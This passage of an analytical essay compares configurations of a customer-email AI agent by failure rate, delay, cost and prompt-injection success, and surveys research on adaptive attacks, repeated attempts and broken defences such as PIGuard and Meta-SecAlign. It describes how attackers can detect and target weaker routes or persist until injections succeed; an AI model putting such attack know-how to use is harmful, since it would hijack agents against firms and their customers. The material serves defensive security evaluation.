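| Average attack success (%) | 25.3 | 26 |
| Attack success on the weakest route (%) | 30 | 26 |
| Failed tasks on the strictest route (%) | 14 for B throughout, 35 for emails sent to D | 14 |

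One email in ten waits 12 seconds for C, so the mix has a much worse tail latency than B. If the firm's delay column recorded tail latency, a weighted sum would still never select B, because it uses only the recorded numbers. But the mix would no longer be a substitute for B, because its real tail latency would be 12 seconds, not the 4.7 seconds that averaging the column gives.

In this example, the firm can fix the delay by switching to a mix that sends 84.5% of emails to A and 15.5% to D. This mix averages 13.9% failed tasks, 3.8 seconds, a 25.97% attack success rate and 2 cents. It still beats B on every average, though only narrowly on attacks, and no email takes more than 4 seconds. The firm should therefore calculate the tail latency of the mix it plans to use.

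The security problem is harder to fix. Any mix of the other configurations that beats B on average must include A, because no mix without A keeps both failures and cost low enough. An attacker who can tell which configuration is handling an email, or influence the choice, can target A, where attacks succeed 30% of the time. Response time may reveal the configuration, since A answers in 4 seconds and C in 12.

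Repeated attempts have a similar effect even if the attacker knows nothing about the route. Suppose that 30% of attack texts always work against A and the rest never do. An attacker who sends the same text three times has a 99.2% chance of reaching A at least once, so nearly 30% of texts succeed within three attempts. If each text also either always or never works against B, repetition leaves B's rate at 26%.

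The gap between 30% and 26% is small, but other mixes can hide much larger gaps. If nine-tenths of traffic goes to a configuration that lets through 1% of attacks and one-tenth goes to one that lets through 91%, the average is 10%, but an attacker who finds the weaker route will get through 91% of the time.

The approvals that Choo and colleagues study depend on the same assumption, because their stakeholders judge a mix by its expected value, a standard model of choice under risk. A regulator who required a minimum level of protection for every customer would not accept a good average instead. Customers might also object if two people who sent the same request were treated differently by chance.

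A router that chooses a model based on the request is often more efficient than one that chooses at random. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes passing a question from a cheap model to an expensive one only if the cheap model's confidence is below a threshold, and reports cost reductions of up to 97% in some tests. But an attacker can steer such a router by rewording an email, whereas rewording has no effect on a random choice.

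### How a rejected option can change the winner

Because weights depend on units, analysts often put every objective on the same scale before adding. The usual way is min-max scaling, which gives the best value in each column a 0 and the worst a 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The scale depends on which options are in the table, so equal weights are less neutral than they look after scaling. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* uses equal weights in the balanced score behind its recommendations. If we leave out F, which no firm would run, and add the four rescaled columns for A to E, D wins with the lowest total, 1.00, ahead of A with 1.10.

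Now suppose a supplier offers a further configuration, G, with 8% failed tasks, 4 seconds of delay, a 60% attack success rate and a cost of 2 cents. The totals change:

| Configuration | Total for A to E | Total with G added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| B | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| C | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E | 2.47 | 2.40 |
| G | – | 1.10 |

A now wins, even though nobody chose G and neither A nor D changed. Adding G widened the attack column's range from 26 to 56 percentage points, so each point of attack success counts for less than half as much as before. With equal weights, one point was worth about 0.23 cents per task before G was added and is worth about 0.11 cents now.

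This gives anyone who prepares the table a way to influence the result. A firm that wanted approval for A, its least protected configuration, could list an even less protected one beside it. The extra option does not have to be on the front. If G failed 10% of tasks instead of 8%, A would dominate it, but listing G would still make A win, with a total of 0.56. Removing dominated options before scaling would stop the firm from using an option like that, but not one on the front.

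The firm can avoid the problem by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0% and 100% for attack success, and keeping them when the list changes. The threshold method does not need scaling. G meets the limits used above but has the highest attack success rate of the options that do, so the method still selects B.

### When a weighted sum is good enough

Firms can still have good reasons to use weighted sums. An auditor can check one with a pocket calculator, and each weight shows how much of one objective the firm would give up for another. A weighted sum always produces an answer, while the threshold method may find that no option qualifies. Raimundo and colleagues point out that a weighted sum adds no constraints, so each step of a search stays as easy as the original problem. This can matter a great deal when there are millions of configurations to search, though it matters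 little for six.

If the front is convex, a weighted sum can reach every part of it, and the remaining difficulty is choosing the weights. Frommann concludes that weighted sums are "simple and useful for well-behaved trade-offs". Raimundo and colleagues also found that their method, which uses only weighted sums, was competitive on problems with non-convex fronts when they measured the results by hypervolume.

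A weighted sum also gives the right answer when the weights are real prices. If every failed task, second of delay and successful attack costs the firm a fixed amount, the sum is the firm's total cost, and the firm should choose the option with the lowest total. Whatever the prices are, some other option is cheaper than B, so B should never be selected.

A weighted sum can give the wrong answer when harm is not proportional to the quantity measured. Suppose that customers tolerate up to 15% failed tasks but leave in large numbers beyond that. No fixed weight per failure can capture this, because a rise from 14% to 16% does far more harm than one from 10% to 12%. The firm can apply the 15% limit first, which removes D, E and F, and then use a weighted sum on the rest. With weights of 0.1 on failed tasks, 2 on delay, 1 on attack success and 1 on cost, B scores 40.4, A 41.0 and C 41.2, so this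 one limit is enough to let a weighted sum select B.

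## Should security have a price or a minimum?

One way to choose from a front is to use a weighted sum with real prices as the weights, which requires estimating how much money failures, delay and successful attacks cost. The alternative is to require every configuration to meet a minimum level of security, however much a less secure one would save. For the email agent, this would be a maximum attack success rate.

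### Prices for errors, delay and refusals

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, make the case for prices. They object that a Pareto front cannot rank a cheap model that makes many mistakes against an expensive one that makes few. To rank them, they ask the firm for three prices: what it would pay to avoid one error, to get an answer one second sooner, and to avoid one abstention, where the model gives no answer. Each task then earns a reward of

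r = −(c + λ_L t + λ_E e + λ_A a),

where c is the cost of running the model and t is the delay. The value of e is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, a is 1 if the model abstains and 0 otherwise, and each λ is a price. The best system has the highest average reward, which means the lowest average total cost.

As an example, Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits. They take an average payout of $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two-thirds of lawsuits, and an error in 1% of diagnoses. The price of an error is the payout multiplied by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit:

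λ_E = $500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333.

The stated result is about $1,000, but the figures behind it give $333. The same figures imply that only one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so the other 1,499 add nothing to the calculated cost, however much they harm patients.

The reward subtracts costs, while some other measures divide them by results. *Cost-of-Pass*, for example, measures the expected cost of one correct answer. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) shows how dividing can mislead. One system costs 1 cent per request and answers 20% of requests correctly, while another costs 10 cents and answers 90% correctly. The first costs 5 cents per correct answer and the second about 11. But if a correct answer is worth $1, the first earns 19 cents per request after costs and the second earns 80.

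Zellinger and Thomson tested their method on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Using June 2025 prices, they compared three models that reason at length before answering (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) with three that do not (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B). The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

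According to the paper's abstract and introduction, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01, or more than $10 if each minute of delay also cost $10. The results section gives $0.20 and $100 for these thresholds, and Zellinger (2026), in *White Elephants and Cash Cows*, repeats the $0.20. Even $0.20 is small, because redoing a five-minute task costs more than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating human work should usually buy the most capable model available. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the thresholds are out of date, but the method still applies.

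They also prove that a firm could recover the whole Pareto front by trying every set of prices, provided that a "regularity" condition holds. The condition requires that, for every set of prices, there are limits on errors, delay and so on under which the system with the lowest running cost is the one the firm would choose at those prices. For every set of limits, there must also be prices that lead to the same choice.

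The second requirement fails for the email agent. Only B meets limits of 14% failed tasks, 5 seconds and a 26% attack success rate, but no prices select B. Requiring this also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because limits can select any point on a front. Zellinger and Thomson reply that a firm can fill such gaps by mixing models at random, which has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

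### What the email agent's attacks would have to cost

The reward formula has room for other events, so the firm can add a price for successful attacks. Suppose each failed task costs it $1 and each second of delay costs 1 cent. Its expected loss to attackers per legitimate task is

attacks per task × loss per successful attack × attack success rate.

Only the attack success rate depends on the configuration, if attackers do not react to the firm's choice. Let x stand for the product of the other two. The total costs per task, in cents, are:

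| Configuration | Running cost | Failed tasks | Delay | Total without attacks | Added by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 0.30x |
| B | 3 | 14 | 5 | 22 | 0.26x |
| C | 7 | 12 | 12 | 31 | 0.09x |
| D | 2 | 35 | 3 | 40 | 0.04x |
| E | 8 | 16 | 13 | 37 | 0.10x |
| F | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A and C cost the same when 16 + 0.30x = 31 + 0.09x, which gives x = 15/0.21, or about 71 cents. The other switches follow in the same way. If a successful attack costs $10,000, each value of x corresponds to a rate of attack:

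| Value of x | Cheapest configuration | Attacks, if each success costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 71 cents | A | Fewer than one in 14,000 tasks |
| 71 cents to $1.80 | C | Between one in 14,000 and one in 5,600 |
| $1.80 to $15 | D | Between one in 5,600 and one in 670 |
| Above $15 | F | More than one in 670 |

B is never the cheapest. F is the cheapest at the top of the range because, if attacks are frequent and expensive enough, the firm is better off without an agent.

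The result also depends on how the firm prices refusals. D's failure rate is 25 percentage points higher than A's, mostly because it refuses more tasks almost immediately. If each of these refusals cost the firm only 50 cents, because the customer knows immediately to telephone instead, D's total without attacks would fall from 40 cents to 27.5. C would then never be the cheapest, because D would have a lower total without attacks and also lets through fewer attacks. The firm would switch from A to D at about 44 cents.

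Pricing security is easier where a business already knows what its failures cost. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents that decide when industrial machines need maintenance. With no attack, the defended system costs $6.90 per decision, including $3.60 for passing doubtful cases to people. Under one combined attack it costs $55 per decision, compared with $587 for an agent protected only by its prompt and $1,065 for an undefended one. Even if the undefended agent cost nothing in normal use, the defence would pay for itself once attackers targeted about one decision in 150.

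In the same study, a missing price would lead someone who saw only the dollar total to choose the undefended agent. Under a different attack, that agent appears to cost $0, because it never acts on the failure forecasts and the cost model doesn't charge for the inspections it orders.

### How often attacks arrive

If the firm handles 10,000 tasks a day, C becomes cheaper than A at about five attacks a week, and D becomes cheaper than C at about 13. Few firms could say before launch whether their attack rate will be above or below these thresholds.

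Researchers have started to count prompt injections outside the laboratory. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports a search of 143 million issues, comments and proposed code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub for text that the site hides from human readers but that AI agents receive. The search found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden or visible instructions to AI systems on 9,676 of 1.2 billion web pages, about eight in a million. Many were not hostile, since some site owners only wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content.

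If each successful attack costs $10,000, A is by far the cheapest configuration at either rate. C would become cheaper only if each successful attack cost more than about $89,000 at the web's rate, or about $2.4 million at GitHub's.

But both figures probably understate the risk to the email agent. Nakibly and Babo counted only concealed text, and Khodayari and colleagues searched for a fixed list of phrases, so each count missed some attacks. More importantly, most web pages and GitHub comments offer an attacker nothing to steal, while the email agent can issue refunds. Even on GitHub, more than half of the attacks targeted the projects' own agents for sorting, reviewing or testing contributions.

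The attack success rate in the table may also be wrong for real attacks. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. None of the five carried out any once they had removed the hidden comments from the attacks. A firm that multiplies a real-world attack rate by a laboratory success rate is combining rates from two different groups of attacks.

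Published cost models have not solved this problem. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) states the general rule that the best level of security spending balances the cost of defence against the expected loss from attacks. *CivicShield* (2026) sets up a break-even calculation for defences that roughly double the cost of each query to a government chatbot. For illustration, it assumes that 0.01% of queries create a legal liability because the chatbot states something false. This rate covers the chatbot's own mistakes, so it is of little use for estimating the risk from attackers.

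Once the agent is running, the firm can count attacks itself. If it saw none in about 42,000 tasks, or four days of email, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 14,000. But the firm would need to recognise every attack, including those that fail. The count would also cover only those four days, and one successful attack could attract many more.

### Rare large losses and losses to customers

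An average can hide the difference between many small losses and one very large one. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the financial return on using language models, includes a breach cost of $10.22 million. If one task in 3.3 million brought an attack that could do this much damage, x would be about $3.10, and D would be the cheapest configuration. If the loss were $10,000 at the same attack rate, x would be 0.3 cents.

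If x is 50 cents, A is the cheapest. At 10,000 tasks a day, A's expected loss to attackers is about $550,000 a year. The formula gives the same result whether that loss comes from 55 successful attacks a year at $10,000 each, which the firm can plan for, or from one $10.22 million breach about every 19 years, which might bankrupt it.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the expected loss is only a lower bound on the cost of security risk for a risk-averse firm. A price based on what the firm would pay to insure against the loss would be more realistic. In the paper's model, a firm facing severe enough breach losses does best not to deploy AI at all, which corresponds to configuration F.

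A firm's own price also leaves out what other people lose. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as what the deploying organisation would pay to avoid it. Suppose an attacker who takes over an account steals $10,000 from a customer, and the firm repays $500. With one attack in 10,000 tasks, x is 5 cents if the firm counts only its own loss and $1 if it also counts the customer's. At 5 cents the firm would choose A, although C costs the firm and its customers the least in total.

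An overseer could ask the firm to repeat the calculation with customers' losses included. This corrects the total, but it still lets savings for most customers offset a severe loss for a few. Saving everyone else eight seconds does not compensate a customer whose account an attacker has emptied.

### Requirements that good scores cannot offset

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a two-stage rule to prevent this. The first stage excludes any use of AI that fails a minimum requirement based on people's rights. These requirements are non-compensatory, meaning that a good score elsewhere cannot make up for failing one. The second stage compares the remaining options on several criteria and allows trade-offs between those criteria. Ahn argues for the minimum requirements because maximising total benefit can justify sacrificing a minority, for example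 by accepting more errors for a small group to raise overall accuracy.

Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) give a more practical reason in *The Moral Check*. They propose yes-or-no gates that halt a release if it breaches a safety requirement, because engineers under commercial pressure tend to bypass voluntary guidelines. Both proposals are arguments about design, and neither shows that such rules reduce harm in practice. Ahn acknowledges having no implementation or experimental data.

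A minimum also makes the choice depend less on the unknown attack rate. If the firm accepts an attack success rate of at most 10%, it can't choose A or B. C is then the cheapest configuration for any x from zero to $1.80, so the firm doesn't need to know whether to expect three attacks a week or ten. If no attacks come, however, it pays 15 cents more per task than it would with A, or $1,500 a day at 10,000 tasks.

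Abbas and colleagues combine the two approaches. They put a price on failures with a defensible cost, such as a refund issued in error, and set a hard limit on the probability of failures that people can only rank by severity, such as disclosing sensitive personal data. They apply the limits first, then use the prices to choose among the systems that meet them. For the email agent, this would mean splitting the attack column in two, with a price for false refunds and a limit for stolen accounts.

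Their limit applies to the probability of a severe failure per request, which again depends on the attack rate. Suppose the firm accepts at most one stolen account per million tasks. At one attack per 100,000 tasks, a configuration could let through 10% of attacks and still meet the limit, so C would pass. At one attack per 10,000, it could let through only 1%, and only F would pass. A limit on the attack success rate doesn't depend on the attack rate, but it doesn't guarantee how many accounts stay safe.

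### Putting objectives in order

A lexicographic rule is a stricter way to protect an objective. It ranks the objectives by importance, compares options on the first, and uses the second only to break a tie. The rule selects F if attack success comes first, and A, the least protected configuration, if failed tasks come first.

In *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, Freitas (2024) argues that researchers neglect this approach. People often know which objective matters more but cannot justify choosing weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33.

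The strict version accepts any loss on lower-ranked objectives for a tiny gain on the top one. If attack success ranks first, a configuration that stops 96.1% of attacks and takes an hour per email ranks above one that stops 96% in 3 seconds. Freitas therefore counts two values as tied if they differ by no more than a tolerance, typically 1–5% of the range. In one example, a model with 69% accuracy ranks above one with 70% because the gap is within the tolerance and the 69% model is fairer.

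However, a tolerance can make the comparisons go round in a circle. Suppose the firm puts attack success first with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, and failed tasks second:

- C and D tie on attacks (9% and 4%), and C fails fewer tasks, so C beats D.
- D and F tie on attacks (4% and 0%), and D fails fewer tasks, so D beats F.
- F and C differ by 9 points on attacks, so F beats C.

No configuration beats all the others, so the winner depends on the order in which the firm compares them. The firm can avoid this cycle by keeping every configuration whose attack success rate is within 5 points of the lowest available, then choosing the one with the fewest failed tasks. But this rule selects D if F is on the list and C if F is not.

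Freitas also proposes combining the lexicographic and Pareto approaches. The user sorts the objectives into groups, applies one approach within each group, and may apply the other between groups. This suits someone who can rank some objectives but not others. A doctor choosing a cancer test might rank finding every cancer above avoiding false alarms, but have no view on whether accuracy matters more than ease of interpretation.

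Not every version of the rule works well for the email agent. Suppose the firm puts attack success and failed tasks in a first group, and delay and cost in a second. It uses dominance within each group and turns to the second only if neither configuration dominates in the first. C then sensibly beats B, because it is better on both attacks and failures. But F beats C, because neither dominates in the first group and F is faster and cheaper. If the firm excludes every configuration that fails more than 15% of tasks, A wins for the same reason. The rule was meant to put protection and usefulness first, but it compares configurations on delay and cost whenever those two conflict. Freitas describes the proposal as a position paper and leaves testing to future work.

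### When delay is the fixed limit

A firm may fix the delay first and accept whatever security fits within it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber did this for a guard on its customer-facing agents. The guard checks each message before the agent sees it and each reply before the user does, so the user waits for both checks. Uber limits the guard to a fixed fraction of the application's total delay, which works out at under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls.

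This limit ruled out models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, because sending requests to an outside provider took too long. Among the models that Uber could run itself, two came closest to meeting its needs:

| Measure | Chosen: Qwen3-30B-A3B | Rejected: Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay (ms) | 95 | 150 |
| Attacks let through (%) | 15 | 7 |
| Legitimate requests allowed (%) | 99–100 | 96–99 |

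The rejected model let through fewer than half as many attacks but took 55 milliseconds longer. At the email agent's price of 1 cent a second, that delay costs about 0.06 cents per request. The model also blocked 1 to 3 more legitimate requests in every hundred, which at $1 each would cost an average of 1 to 3 cents per legitimate request. At these prices, the rejected model would be worth its cost once x passed about 13 to 38 cents, depending on which set of legitimate requests is typical. Most of its added cost would come from blocking legitimate requests, and very little from the delay that ruled it out.

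The rejected model may also now meet the limit. Uber later rebuilt the software that runs the guard, and 90% of calls to the chosen model now finish within about 61 milliseconds. The rejected model took 1.6 times as long in the comparison. At the same ratio, 90% of its calls would finish within about 96 milliseconds, just inside the limit, so it may be worth testing again.

### Using the front to set a minimum

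An overseer who sets a security minimum is also making a trade-off, but in advance. If the overseer requires an attack success rate of at most 8%, the firm has to run D, which fails 35% of legitimate tasks. If the limit were 9%, the firm could run C, which fails 12%. Someone who chose 8% without seeing the options would not know that raising the limit by one percentage point could lower the task failure rate by 23 points.

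The front can show this. The next table gives the cheapest configuration under each possible ceiling. Costs include failed tasks and delay, priced as before, but exclude losses from attacks. The last column divides the extra cost of each step by the reduction in the attack success rate.

| Highest attack success rate allowed (%) | Cheapest configuration | Failed tasks (%) | Delay (s) | Total cost (cents) | Extra cents per point removed |
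|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | A | 10 | 4 | 16 | – |
| 26 to 29 | B | 14 | 5 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 9 to 25 | C | 12 | 12 | 31 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | D | 35 | 3 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 0 to 3 | F | 100 | 0 | 100 | 15 |

Moving from B to C costs a third as much per point as moving from A to B, so an overseer ready to require 26% has good reason to consider 9%. Below 9%, each point costs more than three times as much, and below 4% the only option is to use no agent. Overseers who do not trust the prices can still look at the failed tasks and delay directly. Abbas and colleagues similarly recommend that, if people have not agreed on an exchange rate, analysts should show the front of the systems that meet the limits.

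The overseer should leave some margin for measurement error. If C's true attack success rate is 9%, its measured rate would exceed a 10% ceiling in about 29% of tests with 100 attacks. The firm could run more attacks, or the overseer could state in advance how much uncertainty the rule allows. Otherwise a firm could repeat the test until it passed.

A ceiling also implies a price. Someone who sets the ceiling at 9%, and so chooses C over A, is acting as if x were at least 71 cents. If the firm's own estimate of x is 5 cents, the overseer can ask whether the firm expects fewer attacks or has left out its customers' losses.

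## What happens to the front when attackers adapt?

Delay and cost depend only on the system and its workload, but the attack success rate also depends on attackers, who can rewrite their emails to get past the checking model. Setting a ceiling on attack success overlooks this by treating configuration C's 9% as a fixed property of C, like its 12-second delay. A configuration that stops 91% of standard attacks may stop far fewer adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test.

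### Attack success within a stated budget

The firm can make the security column precise by taking the worst case over the attackers it wants to withstand. Let b be the attacker's budget, meaning the number of attempts, the computing power and the knowledge of the defence. Let A(b) be the set of attackers within that budget. The security of configuration x is then

S(x, b) = max over a in A(b) of P(a achieves its aim against x).

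A larger budget only adds attackers to the set, so S can rise with the budget but never fall. A test covers only some of these attackers, so its result is a lower bound on S, apart from sampling error. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

An attacker's knowledge of a defense can matter as much as its computing power. Melon, a defense that reruns the agent with the user's request hidden, let through 76% of attacks from an automated attacker that knew nothing about it. The rate rose to 95% when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full details of the defense.

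They put no practical limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. A front needs a limit, because if every attempt has some independent chance of success and attackers can try forever, configurations A to E all reach a 100% attack success rate. A then dominates B, C and E, and the front shrinks to A, D and F, as it does without an attack column.

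### Results of adaptive tests

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% under standard attacks to 96% under adaptive ones. On a selected subset of tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

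The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap in an agent running Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best attack developed for the new model 81%. The testers developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the increase does not come from fitting the attacks to the test tasks.

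In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack defences and tested it on 13 benchmarks of question answering and other text tasks. Against Meta-SecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 4–7% of the time on average. The trained attacker succeeded in 87% of single attempts and almost always succeeded within ten attempts.

They then tested seven other defences for usefulness as well as robustness. None was both robust and useful. The defences that preserved usefulness were easy to break, and those that resisted attacks better also blocked a lot of harmless material. All seven protected the same small 4-billion-parameter model, so a larger model might give a better trade-off.

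### How a front from standard tests can mislead

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, closer to a stranger emailing the firm. This attacker learns only whether an attack worked, does not know which defence it faces and has six rounds to improve each attack.

One of the defences, PIGuard (unrelated to Alibaba's PGuard), was a filter that deletes suspicious sentences. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent, PIGuard cut the success rate of standard attacks to 0.0%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than standard attacks did against the same agent with no filter.

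The results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent show what this does to a front. We can compute one front from usefulness and standard attacks, and another from usefulness and adaptive attacks:

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed (%) | Standard attacks that succeed (%) | Adaptive attacks that succeed (%) | On which front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder: tells the agent to ignore instructions in outside text | 68.4 | 39.3 | 40.4 | Both |
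| DataFilter: a model removes instructions from outside text | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 | Both |
| Progent: permission rules on tools | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 | Both |
| ROPE: blocks sensitive actions that use values from outside text | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 | Both |
| DRIFT: checks actions against a plan made in advance | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 | Standard only |
| PIGuard: deletes suspicious sentences | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 | Standard only |
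| CaMeL: plans from the user's request and checks where values come from | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Adaptive only |

The other three defences, and the agent with no defence, are on neither front.

On the standard tests, PIGuard dominates CaMeL, because both stopped every attack and PIGuard completed more tasks. An overseer who saw only those tests would have good reason to discard CaMeL, the only defence that also stopped every adaptive attack. Under adaptive attacks, Progent and ROPE dominate PIGuard.

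A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better. If we take the higher of the two attack figures for each defence, the adaptive front keeps the same members. The evidence against DRIFT is weak, though, because its attack figures differ little from ROPE's, and several of *AutoDojo*'s authors also developed ROPE. The front also leaves out delay and cost, and a small filter such as PIGuard might return to it if they were included.

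Even 28% may understate how often adaptive attacks get past PIGuard. In a different set-up, Nasr and colleagues reached 71% by letting the attacker see the filter's scores. The rate also depends on the task. In Ma and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard 17% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text. The 54% figure comes from only 24 attack cases, but the email agent's work resembles those tasks because it acts on what customers write.

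### What repeated attempts do

Attackers can also send more emails without improving them. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

For the email agent, this gives:

| Configuration | 1 attempt (%) | 5 attempts (%) | 25 attempts (%) | 100 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 83.2 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
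| B | 26 | 77.8 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| C | 9 | 37.6 | 90.5 | over 99.9 |
| D | 4 | 18.5 | 64.0 | 98.3 |

Cuts of the same size on the attack axis can therefore give very different amounts of protection. Cutting the single-attempt rate from 30% to 26% makes almost no difference to an attacker who tries 25 times. A cut from 9% to 5%, also 4 percentage points, lowers that attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 90% to 72%, and a cut from 5% to 1% lowers it from 72% to 22%.

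If all attempts are independent, the configurations rank the same on security at any fixed number of attempts, so the front keeps the same members. But the configuration with the lowest total cost can change. Suppose every attacker tries up to 25 times and stops after one success. Let y be the number of attackers per legitimate task multiplied by the loss from each successful attack. With the previous section's prices for failed tasks and delay, the total costs in cents are about 16 + 1.00y for A, 31 + 0.91y for C and 40 + 0.64y for D.

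A is the cheapest up to about 67 cents, D from there to about 94 cents, and F above that. C is never the cheapest, although it was over a wide range when the calculation counted single attempts. C's checking model mostly delays a persistent attacker, while the firm pays for the check on every email.

Real attempts are rarely independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula's prediction is close for ten attempts (38%) but much too high for a hundred (99%). Some cases are much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts add less once attackers have succeeded on the easy ones. CAISI's tests show the same effect. The average success rate across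 five malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, while the formula, applied to the average, would predict nearly 100%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by assuming that the chance of success varies between cases according to a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When α = 1, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

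N / (N + β).

Setting β to about 10.1 matches C's 9% at one attempt but gives 71% at 25 attempts, instead of 90%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than either formula predicts.

Differences between cases can also change which configurations are on the front. Suppose one in ten of the firm's test attacks asks for a small refund. If E always allows these attacks and always stops the rest, its attack success rate is 10% however often attackers repeat each attack. If every attempt against C has an independent 9% chance of success, C is slightly safer than E at one attempt but far less safe at 25. At 25 attempts, C would therefore no longer dominate E, and E would join the front.

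### How security figures go out of date

A configuration can become less secure without changing at all. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used teams of AI agents as attackers. They had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 invented scenarios, and the researchers varied which model the attackers used:

| Defending model | Older attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts (%) | Newer attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts (%) | Newer attacker, full budget (%) |
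|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |

A firm that tested Gemini 3.7 Flash with the older attacker would have seen attacks succeed in 21% of scenarios. With the newer attacker, they succeed in 69%. Newer defenders often do better, but even Gemini 4 Argon, which stopped every attack from the older attacker, failed in a third of scenarios against the newer attacker at full budget.

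Attackers also improve with experience. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, an attacker that started with no stored strategies succeeded in 65% of scenarios, and in 95% when it could save what worked and reuse it in later scenarios. Yin and colleagues raised their attacker's single-attempt success rate against GPT-5-nano from 24% to 52% by training it on more varied tasks.

The rates in the table are probably higher than a firm would see in a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. They also gave attackers harmless goals, which a model may be less likely to refuse. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those protections on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts in 6 of 80 scenarios. The two tests differed in several ways, so comparing them does not show how much the protections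 contributed.

Delay and cost also change over time, but the firm can see the changes in its logs and bills. A security figure can go out of date without any sign until an attack succeeds.

### Budgets, dates and retests

The firm could plot attack success at 1, 25 and 100 attempts instead of giving one figure, and label each point with the date, the attacking model and what the attacker knew. An overseer could then see whether a configuration's advantage holds against a more persistent or better-informed attacker.

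Evaluators may not have to test every attack budget in full. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per case to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The prediction applies only to the attack, model and judge used to collect the data, so it can't show how well a new kind of attack would work.

The firm also has to attack every configuration equally hard, or the one it attacks least will look safest. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) recommend matched budgets when comparing attacks. They found that one method led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 after they changed how many responses and searches each could use.

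More attempts also give an unreliable judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, without any attack method. A judge model counted half the requests as successful, while a simple search for refusal phrases counted all of them, even though some answers were incoherent or irrelevant. The firm can avoid much of this problem by checking its account records.

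Adaptive tests are expensive. At 5 cents per test, 100 fixed attacks on one configuration cost $5. Using up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios could cost $1,600, plus the cost of running the attacker. Most firms cannot run large-scale human tests, such as a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, which involved more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people.

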